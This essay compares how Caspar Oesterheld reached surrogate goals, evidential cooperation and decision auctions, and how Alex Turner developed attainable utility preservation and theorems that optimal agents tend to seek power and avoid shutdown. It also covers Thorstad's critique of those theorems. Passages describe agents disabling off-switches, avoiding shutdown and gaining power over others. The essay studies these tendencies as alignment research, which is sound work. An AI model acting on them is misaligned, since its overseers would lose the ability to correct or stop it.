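Garrabrant's history covers one discovery, whereas Caspar Oesterheld described three in his 2024 interview with Chi Nguyen, each reached in a different way. He found surrogate goals after months of work on one problem. He thought of evidential cooperation in large worlds within about a day of a conversation, and he developed decision auctions by extending other people's papers on prediction markets. Three successes are a small sample, but because they all belong to one person, differences in talent can't explain why he reached them differently. We can also ask whether a habit he credits with one result was necessary for the others.

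### Surrogate goals

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. His rival Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses this example. To illustrate it with some invented figures, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $600 and earn Alice $600, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and the agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time. Alice's expected gain from making the threat is then 0.7 × 600 − 0.3 × 100 = $390, and Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 1,000 = $720.

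Bob now gives his agent a surrogate goal. The agent will mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and work just as often, so she still expects to gain $390. Bob expects to lose only 0.7 × $600 = $420, because he loses nothing if she burns her money. This makes him $300 better off. Alice has no reason to prefer either threat, but Bob can give her a reason to choose the new one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the old one.

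Bob could also have built an agent that never gives in. That would cost Alice her $390 if she believed it, and she might retaliate to discourage such moves. Baumann (2017) points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that this punishment would harm what the victim really cares about.

Oesterheld had been thinking about agents of the second kind for a long time. He was studying how two factions with powerful AI might bargain, and had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work on this over two years. Much of that went into narrow projects, such as modelling how moral advocacy in China might affect the bargaining problems that would come up in practice. He considered these projects important at the time, though he may already have suspected that he would no longer think so in ten years. On most days he also thought about bargaining in general, on walks or in discussions,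 which took up at least a tenth of his research time.

Oesterheld kept running into the same problem. One could give an AI values that made it strong in bargaining, but that was just another way of bargaining aggressively. He would start again when he thought he had a new idea, usually find that it was wrong or solved nothing, and return to the subject days or months later. In 2016 he was discussing the problem again with his colleague Tobias Baumann when he wondered whether he could make the change in values less bad for the other side. In Bob's case, this means replacing an agent that never gives in with one that gives in as often as Bob would, but to a threat that can't hurt him.

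Oesterheld believes he would have missed this if he had refused to go over familiar arguments again. He claims less for the narrow projects, which he describes as something to do because nobody can think about a whole research area at the most general level all day, and "you have to pass the time somehow". He also warns against projects with no visible purpose, because a researcher can spend a long time on technical questions that have little to do with anything.

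Baumann wrote in his acknowledgements that Oesterheld first brought up the idea in a conversation with him. Oesterheld may have thought of it during that conversation or earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea as protection against a different danger, an AI that ends up maximizing what it should prevent. He rejected it because an agent with a surrogate goal might want to change its goals again, for example by adding a second surrogate to protect the first. Baumann thinks an agent could avoid this by also valuing its current goals. So having the idea didn't require two years of work on bargaining, although that work may explain why Oesterheld kept it when Yudkowsky didn't.

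Baumann also worked out what a surrogate goal would need. His example was preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal wouldn't interfere with ordinary decisions. But the threatener has to believe the agent holds the goal, and an agent that has already adopted it has a motive to keep it secret. The threatener might also threaten the original and surrogate goals at once. And if platinum became cheap, threats would be cheaper to carry out, so the agent might face more of them.

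### From a trick to a definition

Oesterheld worked with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to find the general principle behind his trick. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes that are Pareto improvements no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved.

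In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves it to a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for each country whatever its rival does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. Both will therefore arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight.

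The parliaments can agree to forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat demands from both sides as if they meant war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Choices | Armed | Unarmed, true payoffs | Unarmed, payoffs the commissions act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
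| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Suppose each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. Without the agreement, war would break out one time in sixteen, so the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know that probability to see that the agreement can't make them worse off. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could arm and invade.

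Π(G) is the outcome the representatives would reach in a game G. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if every original player is certain to get at least as much from Π(G′) as from Π(G), by that player's own values. To show that a given G′ qualifies, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that removing such options doesn't affect their play. They also assume that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

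The second assumption is the weak point, because the commissions know that war no longer follows if both demand the desert. If Aliceland's commission now demands the desert when it previously would not have, Bobbesia may get 0 instead of 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The same worry arises for language models, since a model may be less likely to give in to a threat that it can identify as harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in to both equally often. Describing the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Splitting the task into three separate prompts worked much better. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. In the second, it rewrites that threat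 as an ordinary one, and in the third, it makes a decision without any mention of surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) came slightly closer to the target but had more side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, fine-tuned models changed their behavior by about 9%, compared with at most 1 to 5% for the three prompts. The models were old by 2026, and the scenarios allowed only two answers, giving in or refusing. Still, the researchers knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals, which Oesterheld had proposed ten years before.

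Theorists took up the idea sooner. Oesterheld and Conitzer's full paper, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, appeared in a journal in October 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who act through computer programs that renegotiate. If the programs' default moves would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

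In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players choose symbolic moves, which an agreement then turns into real actions and payments. They apply this to a version of Chicken in which both players get −9 if both dare, a lone darer gets 5 and the other player 1, and both get 3 if both swerve. Their agreement halves every payoff and adds 2.5, so the players get −2 each if both dare, 5 and 3 if only one does, and 4 each if both swerve. Neither player is worse off in any outcome, and halving every payoff and adding a constant never changes which option a player prefers. The extra value comes from a move called Concede, which the second player would never choose unprompted. It gives the first player 8 and the second 0, and if the first player pays the second 3, they end up with 5 and 3.

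Other people have built on the result, but few are outsiders. Sauerberg and Oesterheld name three earlier works that developed the original paper. Oesterheld co-wrote two of them, and Jesse Clifton, who also worked on the language-model experiments, co-wrote the third.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld's second idea concerns agents that can never communicate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduces it with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't confer. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which earns the defector $5. A player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But each player gets only $5 if everyone defects, compared with $38 if everyone cooperates.

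Suppose the letter adds that Hofstadter chose these twenty people because they think alike. A player's own choice is then evidence about what the others will choose. If she expects at least three more of them to cooperate when she cooperates than when she defects, cooperating gains her at least $6 in expectation and loses her only $5. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning because it ranks an action by what she should expect to happen given that she takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it favors defecting. When Hofstadter tried a version on twenty friends, he hoped they would cooperate, but 14 defected.

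On Earth, we usually have better evidence about other people's behavior than our own choices provide. Oesterheld applied the argument to the whole universe. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. If so, it would contain a great many beings who reason as we do but want different things.

Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant beings who value art and science. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world full of both art and suffering, and faces the reverse choice. The two will never meet or find out what the other chose, but if they reason alike, the first person's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too, and both gain. The correlation between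 any two agents may be very weak, but with enough agents it can outweigh the direct effects of the choice. Oesterheld concluded that all who accept the argument should act on the same weighted sum of everyone's goals.

Oesterheld himself points out that no experiment can settle whether this is right. If someone cooperates with an exact copy of herself and does well, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so she would have done better by defecting.

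Oesterheld had the idea hours, or perhaps a day, after a call with two people at the Foundational Research Institute, CLR's predecessor. They had discussed how agents might affect each other's decisions without causal contact. In his 2017 acknowledgements, he mentions only one of them, Lukas Gloor. Oesterheld had read about decision theory and AI but hadn't researched either deeply or thought much about what it means for distant agents to be correlated.

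The idea seems so obvious to Oesterheld that he can hardly imagine learning about acausal reasoning without thinking of it. His best guess is that he happened to have the right ideas in mind at the same time and then judged the combination important. People around him often talked about very large universes. He was used to the view that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which makes it easy to picture agents who reason alike but want different things. He was also used to showing that one problem can be restated as another, from theoretical computer science.

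His own literature review suggests that it was less obvious than he remembers. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) contains the most thorough discussion of superrationality, Hofstadter's name for this kind of cooperation, that Oesterheld knew of. Drescher also discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics but never connects the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Paul Almond had mentioned particular applications of the combination in passing, but neither developed them. So the second part of Oesterheld's explanation, that he thought the combination important, may matter more than the first.

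Writing it up took two years, so the idea dates from about 2015. He decided early to write one long report, outlined it, and then did most of the research to fill in the outline. The report is more than a hundred pages long and covers topics far from the main argument, such as infinite ethics and simulated worlds. In hindsight, he would spend less time on technical side questions, and he thinks he could have finished about six months sooner if he had prioritized speed. CLR's *Overview* lists further work on the idea up to 2025 but says the idea isn't currently among the organization's research priorities.

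### Decision auctions

Oesterheld says he came up with his first two ideas more or less by accident. The third began with the practical question of how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory with limited computing power. Logical induction looked like a good start, despite its known problems with decisions. Because it resembles a prediction market, Oesterheld turned to the research on such markets. He found that researchers in that field had run into essentially the same problem, and took this as a sign that he was looking in the right place.

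The difficulty appears even with a single adviser. Suppose a company can choose between a project with a 0.6 chance of success and one with a 0.1 chance. It asks the adviser to recommend one and forecast its chance of success, and pays him according to the forecast's accuracy. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If he recommends the better project and honestly forecasts 0.6, his expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If he recommends the worse project and honestly forecasts 0.1, it is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the company pays $100 times one minus the error, he expects $76 for recommending the better project and $91 for the worse one. He earns more by recommending the worse project, even with an honest forecast, because its near-certain failure is easier to predict.

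*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues, 2014) offers a solution in which the company asks for a forecast on every option, then chooses partly at random, so that each option has some chance of being chosen. When it takes an option that had only a 1% chance, it multiplies the expert's score by 100. On average, every forecast then counts in full, and the expert has no reason to steer the choice. Oesterheld couldn't use this because he wanted an agent that doesn't choose at random. But the paper gave him a precise way to describe the problem, which he found much easier to work with than a vague question about how an agent might behave.

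To remedy this, Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2020 conference paper *Decision Scoring Rules* proposes giving the expert shares in the project. If each share pays $1 on success, it is worth 60 cents under the better project and 10 cents under the worse one, so he wants the company to choose well. To learn his forecast too, the company can sell him shares at prices that start at 1 cent and rise by a cent with each share. If he recommends the better project, he does best to stop at about 60 shares, which reveals his estimate. He pays $18.30 for shares worth $36, an expected profit of $17.70. With the worse project, he would stop at about 10 shares and expect to make 45 cents.

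Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every payment rule that never rewards bad advice or a false forecast is essentially a way of giving or selling such shares. The company can reward the expert for revealing the expected value of the option he recommends, but not for revealing other things, such as its risk, because that reward would sometimes lead him to recommend an option just because it is easy to predict. If there are several experts, the company must not let any of them bet against the project, since anyone who did would gain from bad advice.

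This last result bears on the problem that had stopped logical induction, where a pessimistic trader's void bets led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. In a decision auction, traders bid for the right to make the choice and collect the proceeds. A trader who would take the $10 can bid up to $10 without losing money, while one who would take the $5 can't profitably bid more than $5, and the pessimist can only decline to bid. Oesterheld later developed this into a theory of bounded inductive rationality with Demski, under Conitzer's guidance.

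So he had answered his original question. *Decision Scoring Rules* opens with a firm hiring a consultant, so its readers might not guess what that question was. Nguyen's notes describe the steps in this account as "highly idealised", so the actual research probably included wrong turns that appear in neither the interview nor the paper.

### Comparing his explanations

Oesterheld attributes surrogate goals to immersion, since he spent months on bargaining and went over the same ideas many times. Immersion doesn't explain evidential cooperation, which he thought of within about a day without studying the subject deeply. He is unsure how much immersion matters. Sometimes a well-defined technical question preoccupies him for days, often unpleasantly. More often, his research stays at the back of his mind for perhaps a quarter of his free evening time when nothing else distracts him.

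Oesterheld credits evidential cooperation to having the right ideas in one mind, but that doesn't explain much about how he reached surrogate goals. He had known about threats and about changing an AI's values throughout those two years, but he hadn't yet asked a question about the other side's interests.

A borrowed formal framework clearly helped with decision auctions, but Oesterheld had no such framework when he found the other two ideas. It might have hindered him with surrogate goals, because game theory usually takes the players' goals as given and his idea was to change them. The formal work on surrogate goals followed about five years later and showed which assumptions the idea needed.

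The kind of problem probably explains much of the difference. For decision auctions, Oesterheld could state what he wanted precisely enough to search for it and to reject a solution that relied on chance. He had no comparable test of success for bargaining between AI systems, so he had to keep trying ideas and seeing what was wrong with them.

Conversation played a part in both accidental discoveries. This is weaker evidence that conversation helps produce discoveries than it looks, because Oesterheld spent much of those two years discussing bargaining and nobody counted the conversations that produced nothing.

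Oesterheld now expects advanced AI to arrive sooner than he once did, and he prefers research with a shorter, more concrete path to being useful. Of his three results, only decision auctions began as that kind of research. He was not looking for the other two, evidential cooperation and safe Pareto improvements, but Nguyen, who works in the same field, considers them among the field's most important concepts.

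## Impact measures and power-seeking theorems, 2018 to 2022

Oesterheld arrived at decision auctions by asking how to build a particular kind of agent, and Alex Turner's doctoral research at Oregon State University also began with a practical question. In the spring of 2018, he started looking for a way to stop AI systems from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because its designers rewarded it for crossing the room without considering credit cards.

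Researchers call such damage a side effect. Designers can't list every possible side effect, so Turner wanted an impact measure, which is a general penalty for drastic actions. He thought it would be easier to recognize a drastic action than to describe exactly what people want. An AI with a roughly right goal and a good penalty might then do useful work without wrecking anything.

### What an agent can still do

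Earlier impact measures measured how much an agent changed the state of the world. Turner came to think this was the wrong quantity to measure. A bomb that goes off in a city matters because it ruins people's lives, but nobody would care if the same bomb changed the world by going off in an empty desert. On this view, an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they can get what they want.

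Turner had already made one flawed attempt at an impact measure, and he remembers discovering the next one in a single scene. After coffee with a friend, he went to the library, listened to music from the anime series *Attack on Titan*, stared at a whiteboard until inspiration came, and wrote down a new equation. He told this story years later. Dunbar found that scientists forget the intermediate steps, so Turner's account may leave some out, as may Garrabrant's story of his walk to work.

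The equation became attainable utility preservation (AUP). In its simplest form, an agent in situation s that takes action a receives

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average runs over a list of other goals, which Turner generated at random in his first experiments. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on the ith of these goals after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is how well it could do after doing nothing.

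In one of his test environments, an agent can reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or it can take a longer route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short route earns 10 and the long one 9. Suppose also that the agent could score 6, 6, 4 and 4 on four random goals if it stood still, but 2, 6, 0 and 4 once the crate is stuck. The average change is 2, so with λ = 1 the short route is worth 8. The long route leaves the crate free and is still worth about 9, so the agent takes it.

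The penalty also applies when the agent gains abilities. In another test, the agent will soon be shut down permanently unless it disables a switch. Doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain in ability. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Turner said that at many penalty strengths the agent lets the shutdown happen, although the task reward alone would lead it to disable the switch.

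It is surprising that random goals help, since they contain no information about crates or off-switches. Turner and his co-authors later tried AUP in much larger worlds adapted from Conway's Game of Life, in which the agent had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns that its reward didn't account for. One automatically generated goal was enough to make the agent careful, and it sometimes did better at the task than one trained on the task alone.

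However, the comparison with doing nothing caused problems. Filan brought up a case from a paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing means a broken vase, so closing the door changes what the agent will be able to do and incurs a penalty. Comparing instead with a world in which the agent had never acted would give an agent that cured cancer a reason to kill as many people as the cancer would have killed, since that would return its abilities to what they would have been without the cure. Turner said he had no clean way to separate the two cases.

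By then he also doubted that AUP would help much with highly capable AI. Even if someone built a reliable way to limit an AI's impact, competing firms would each be tempted to raise the limit a little further.

### Solving an easier problem first

Turner described the tactic behind much of this work in a 2020 post on problem relaxation. A researcher who is stuck can drop some of the problem's conditions, solve what remains, and then try to restore the dropped conditions. This helps because every added condition makes a solution harder to find. In Turner's example, getting to the supermarket is easier than computing the fastest route there, which is easier than computing the fastest route for someone who runs backwards and does jumping jacks every few seconds.

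AUP relaxes the alignment problem in two ways. First, it tries only to keep an AI able to pursue the right goal after somebody corrects it, whereas the full problem is to give the AI that goal. Second, it measures the AI's abilities in place of people's, which nobody can measure. People mind a broken vase because they can no longer use it, so ideally the penalty would track what people can do. Turner didn't know how to write down everything a person can do, but an AI's designers know its possible actions. If people can still direct the AI, they can still get done whatever it can do for them. If they can't, it will carry on with a milder version of the wrong task.

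He also simplified the setting by working with small worlds that the agent can see completely, and the theorems that followed assumed an agent that always makes the best possible choice. These simplifications made proofs possible, and most of the later disagreement is about whether anyone managed to remove them.

### Measuring power

When Turner wrote the first AUP paper in 2019, he couldn't explain why random goals worked. He had the intuition that an agent that dies can't achieve any goal, and that one that gets faster can achieve most goals better. To learn more, he worked through what AUP would do in tiny environments. He realized that he was also studying instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favor the same intermediate steps.

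At one point he suspected there was no deep explanation, just a collection of separate facts. That didn't feel right, so he kept looking for "the minimal working example of my confusion", meaning the most trivial case that still puzzled him. He kept a list of open questions and went back to it whenever he understood something new. He reasoned that few people worked on alignment and most of his questions were probably still open, so he didn't search the literature first. Oesterheld did search the literature first for his work on decision auctions, and found the precise statement he needed in research on prediction markets.

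Turner's examples were Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and chosen action alone. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen. A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total discounted reward. That total, starting from state s, is the optimal value V*(s, γ).

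Philosophers often define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), this becomes the average optimal value over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and has no control over that reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step.

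Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and collects the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. At a hub, the agent can move to any of k permanent end states. It will choose the one with the highest reward, so the hub's POWER is the expected maximum of k random numbers. On average, k random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal pieces, and k of those pieces lie below the highest point, so the hub's POWER is k/(k + 1), or 3/4 with three end states.

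Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to the three-way hub. If it is very impatient (γ near 0), it compares only the reward for being shut down with the reward for standing in the hub, so half of reward functions favor the hub. As γ approaches 1, its choice depends almost entirely on where it can end up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the hub, so the share of reward functions favoring the hub rises to three quarters.

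The hub's POWER and the share of reward functions that favor it are both 3/4 only because shutdown leads to a single end state. If that branch led to two end states, the hub's POWER would still be 3/4, but only 3/5 of reward functions would favor it.

The choice that is best for most goals doesn't always have the most POWER, so the link between the two isn't true by definition. Turner gives the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a turn on an upgrade that adds the last spot would increase their power slightly, but leaving at once is better for nearly every destination. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

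### What "most reward functions" means

The first version of the theory assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed. Real tasks don't have such rewards, and a critic could always propose another distribution, such as one that rewards only shutdown. For about a year, Turner tried every three months or so to generalize his results. He failed repeatedly before he found the right form, and by July 2021 the theorems no longer needed the assumption.

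His solution was to count rearrangements. For example, a reward function might give shutdown 9 and the three end states beyond the hub 5, 2 and 1. A patient agent with these rewards will shut down. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in only six of them. The other 18 favor the hub. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit and compare the rearrangements to voters. They say that one option is at least as likely as another to be optimal for "most" reward functions if at least as many rearrangements favor it as favor the other, whichever reward function one starts with.

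The main theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, all that matters about a policy is the share of time it will eventually spend in each state, which we can call its long-run pattern. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns the agent can reach. The theorem has two conditions:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. In this sense D contains a copy of D′.
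- Every other pattern that could be strictly best for some reward function uses only states that appear in neither D nor D′.

If both hold, for most reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal pattern. If D also contains a pattern outside the copy that could be strictly best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false.

The proof matches each reward function under which D′ beats D with one under which D beats D′, by swapping the rewards of the paired states. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so no two functions have the same match, and at least as many favor D as favor D′. In the example, D′ contains only shutdown, D contains the three other end states, and the swap exchanges shutdown with any one of the three.

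As a corollary, such agents tend not to stay forever in any single state when they have others to choose from. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so they tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, without giving the agent the game's score. They show that for most reward functions the agent should avoid being eaten by a ghost, because thousands of outcomes are available only if it stays alive.

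A similar theorem covers agents that care less about the distant future. It holds at every discount rate but requires a stricter match between the two sets of options. Turner illustrates this with someone planning a shopping trip who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. After asking for a lift, the person could still do anything they could have done after the insult, and they would have some further options.

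The power-seeking result also depends on how one divides the world into states and which goals one counts. Filan asked what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same blank screen, instead of one showing the final board. Turner replied that infinitely patient agents then need not tend to stay alive. He had also found that the tendency disappears if goals can depend on the whole history of what the agent did and saw. At least in worlds without chance, exactly as many of those goals favor going left as going right.

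### Dropping the perfect agent

Optimal policies are unrealistic because nobody can compute the best move in every situation. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and his adviser Prasad Tadepalli, does not assume optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function or a number, and chooses between two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from the smaller set to the larger.

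The simplest example is a procedure whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes its choice from A to B, so it chooses B for five of the six settings. The theorem is that when a procedure is retargetable in this way and one set of outcomes is larger than the other, most settings lead to the larger set. It doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses A whatever the setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable. Staying alive leaves more outcomes open than dying, so a retargetable procedure chooses to stay alive under most settings.

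This restored one of the conditions that Turner had relaxed. In the dissertation, Turner adds that useful training methods are often retargetable, because developers want to train for many different purposes. He also shows that the tendency becomes stronger as more power is at stake. But the theorem still counts settings, and it doesn't predict which of them a developer will choose or what goals a system trained that way will develop.

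### Regrets in 2022 and 2024

Soon after finishing his PhD, Turner published his first retrospective, *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. In it, he says he is proud of having clarified instrumental convergence and of two papers, one on AUP and one on power-seeking, that a leading machine learning conference had singled out. He calls AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with roughly human breadth of ability), but still finds it remarkable that preserving one random goal produces cautious behavior.

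Turner mostly regretted how he had chosen what to work on. In 2019, Filan suggested that he draw an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable because he wouldn't know where each piece went, and he told himself that reading more papers would be a better way to work that out. He later decided that this was a rationalization. Proving new theorems felt good and the problems had clear boundaries, so he kept proving theorems whether or not they mattered.

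He had also worried about what people would think, and he wrote defensively, afraid that somebody would attack a whole post over one careless step. He studied topology and analysis partly because he felt he had to catch up with better-known researchers, and when one of them wrote something confusing, he assumed he was misreading it. To show what he gained by dropping this habit, he describes doubting a textbook claim that dogs are born salivating at the sight of food. After eight minutes of searching, he found Pavlov's lectures, which report that puppies raised only on milk didn't salivate when they first saw bread or meat.

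This is hard to reconcile with his interview a year earlier, where he credited his results to thinking from first principles without expecting others to have already found the answers. Both accounts may be true. He seems to have been independent in solving the problem he had chosen, but much less so in judging whether it was the right problem.

In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post introducing the theorems. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it might damage readers' intuitions.

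By October 2024, Turner was both prouder of the work and more regretful about it. He looked back happily on a dissertation with 281 theorems, and said he had found elegant definitions for meaningful concepts. But he now thought the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, a confusion common on LessWrong around 2018. He had since argued that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. He sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people about what training is likely to produce.

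He criticized impact measures less harshly. The old worry that a robot would smash vases to clean a room faster seemed dated to him, because a robot running on a language model would not take the request so literally, though it might still knock one over by mistake. He thought AUP might one day help such systems check with their users before taking drastic actions, or that simply asking the systems to check might be enough.

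In 2022 he regretted the time he had spent on the theorems, and by 2024 he also regretted their effect on readers. The second regret is more serious because it would apply even if the work had taken little time.

### A paper that persuades

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher whose example of the open door had been a problem for AUP, disagreed with him in the comments in 2022. She agreed that impact measures weren't very useful for alignment except as deconfusion, and she had stopped working on them too. But she had a higher opinion of the power-seeking theorems, which she often recommended to colleagues over Steve Omohundro's informal 2008 essay *The Basic AI Drives*. She later extended the theorems to trained agents in a 2023 paper with Janos Kramar.

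Turner told Filan that the papers had perhaps shifted a handful of people's views significantly, and had taken no one from complete disbelief to complete belief. Some alignment researchers had thought that instrumental convergence always held, so they became suspicious of his model when it showed that convergence sometimes fails.

Krakovna's defense and Turner's later regret are both about the effect of presenting the argument as a theorem. A theorem can win over readers who would dismiss an essay, but they may then believe more than it proves. Turner and colleagues cautioned in the paper that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power, that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely in practice than others. In 2021 Turner also said that the paper alone shouldn't much change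 anyone's view of the real-world risk.

### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case that the theorems don't support the fears people attach to them, first in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The June 2026 version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), begins by separating claims that the literature often conflates. Power may help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it, because agents have other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. And an agent that does pursue some power may not pursue enough to take control from humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that agents would pursue that much.

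Thorstad argues that the theorems don't explain why an AI would try to take over. They show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would explain only why we couldn't stop an AI that was already trying. POWER is also just the ability to achieve one's own goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that seeking POWER leads to grabbing resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when it disempowers anyone else.

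His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can wander there counting sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten possible end states and the hub still has three, then ten thirteenths of reward functions, about 77%, favor Dreamland. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy fix and the danger isn't lasting. If a clever agent would instead see that counting sheep in ten places is much like being off, then we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

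This argument builds on the difficulty Filan had found with Pac-Man's final screen. A defender could reply that Turner's states stand for outcomes that differ in ways that tend to matter for an agent's goals. For most purposes, ten uses for a factory differ more than ten ways to count sheep. That seems right, but it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorems had seemed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

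Thorstad's last objection is that the model leaves out what matters, which is how an agent came by its values. It has nothing corresponding to an upbringing or, for an AI, to training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 rearrangements rank a crime highest, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

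This is a strong objection to reading the count as a probability. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that training will go well. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumors for research, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do when it acts on its own. Turner had already made a similar point in his dissertation. He answered the objection that a smart AI would know what we want by writing that it may know and still not do it.

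### Failed or misapplied?

Turner wanted to know when different goals favor the same actions, and he got a precise answer. He also found that the answer changes with details such as the final screen of a video game. This was part of the success, because nobody arguing informally had noticed how much depended on such details. The original formula was incomplete as an account of power over other people, but others have built on its definitions. *Summary of the sequence* describes an extension of POWER to several agents at once. In its experiments, agents with unrelated goals tended to compete unless somebody deliberately aligned them. This partly explains how having power is linked to taking it from others, although the experiments were small.

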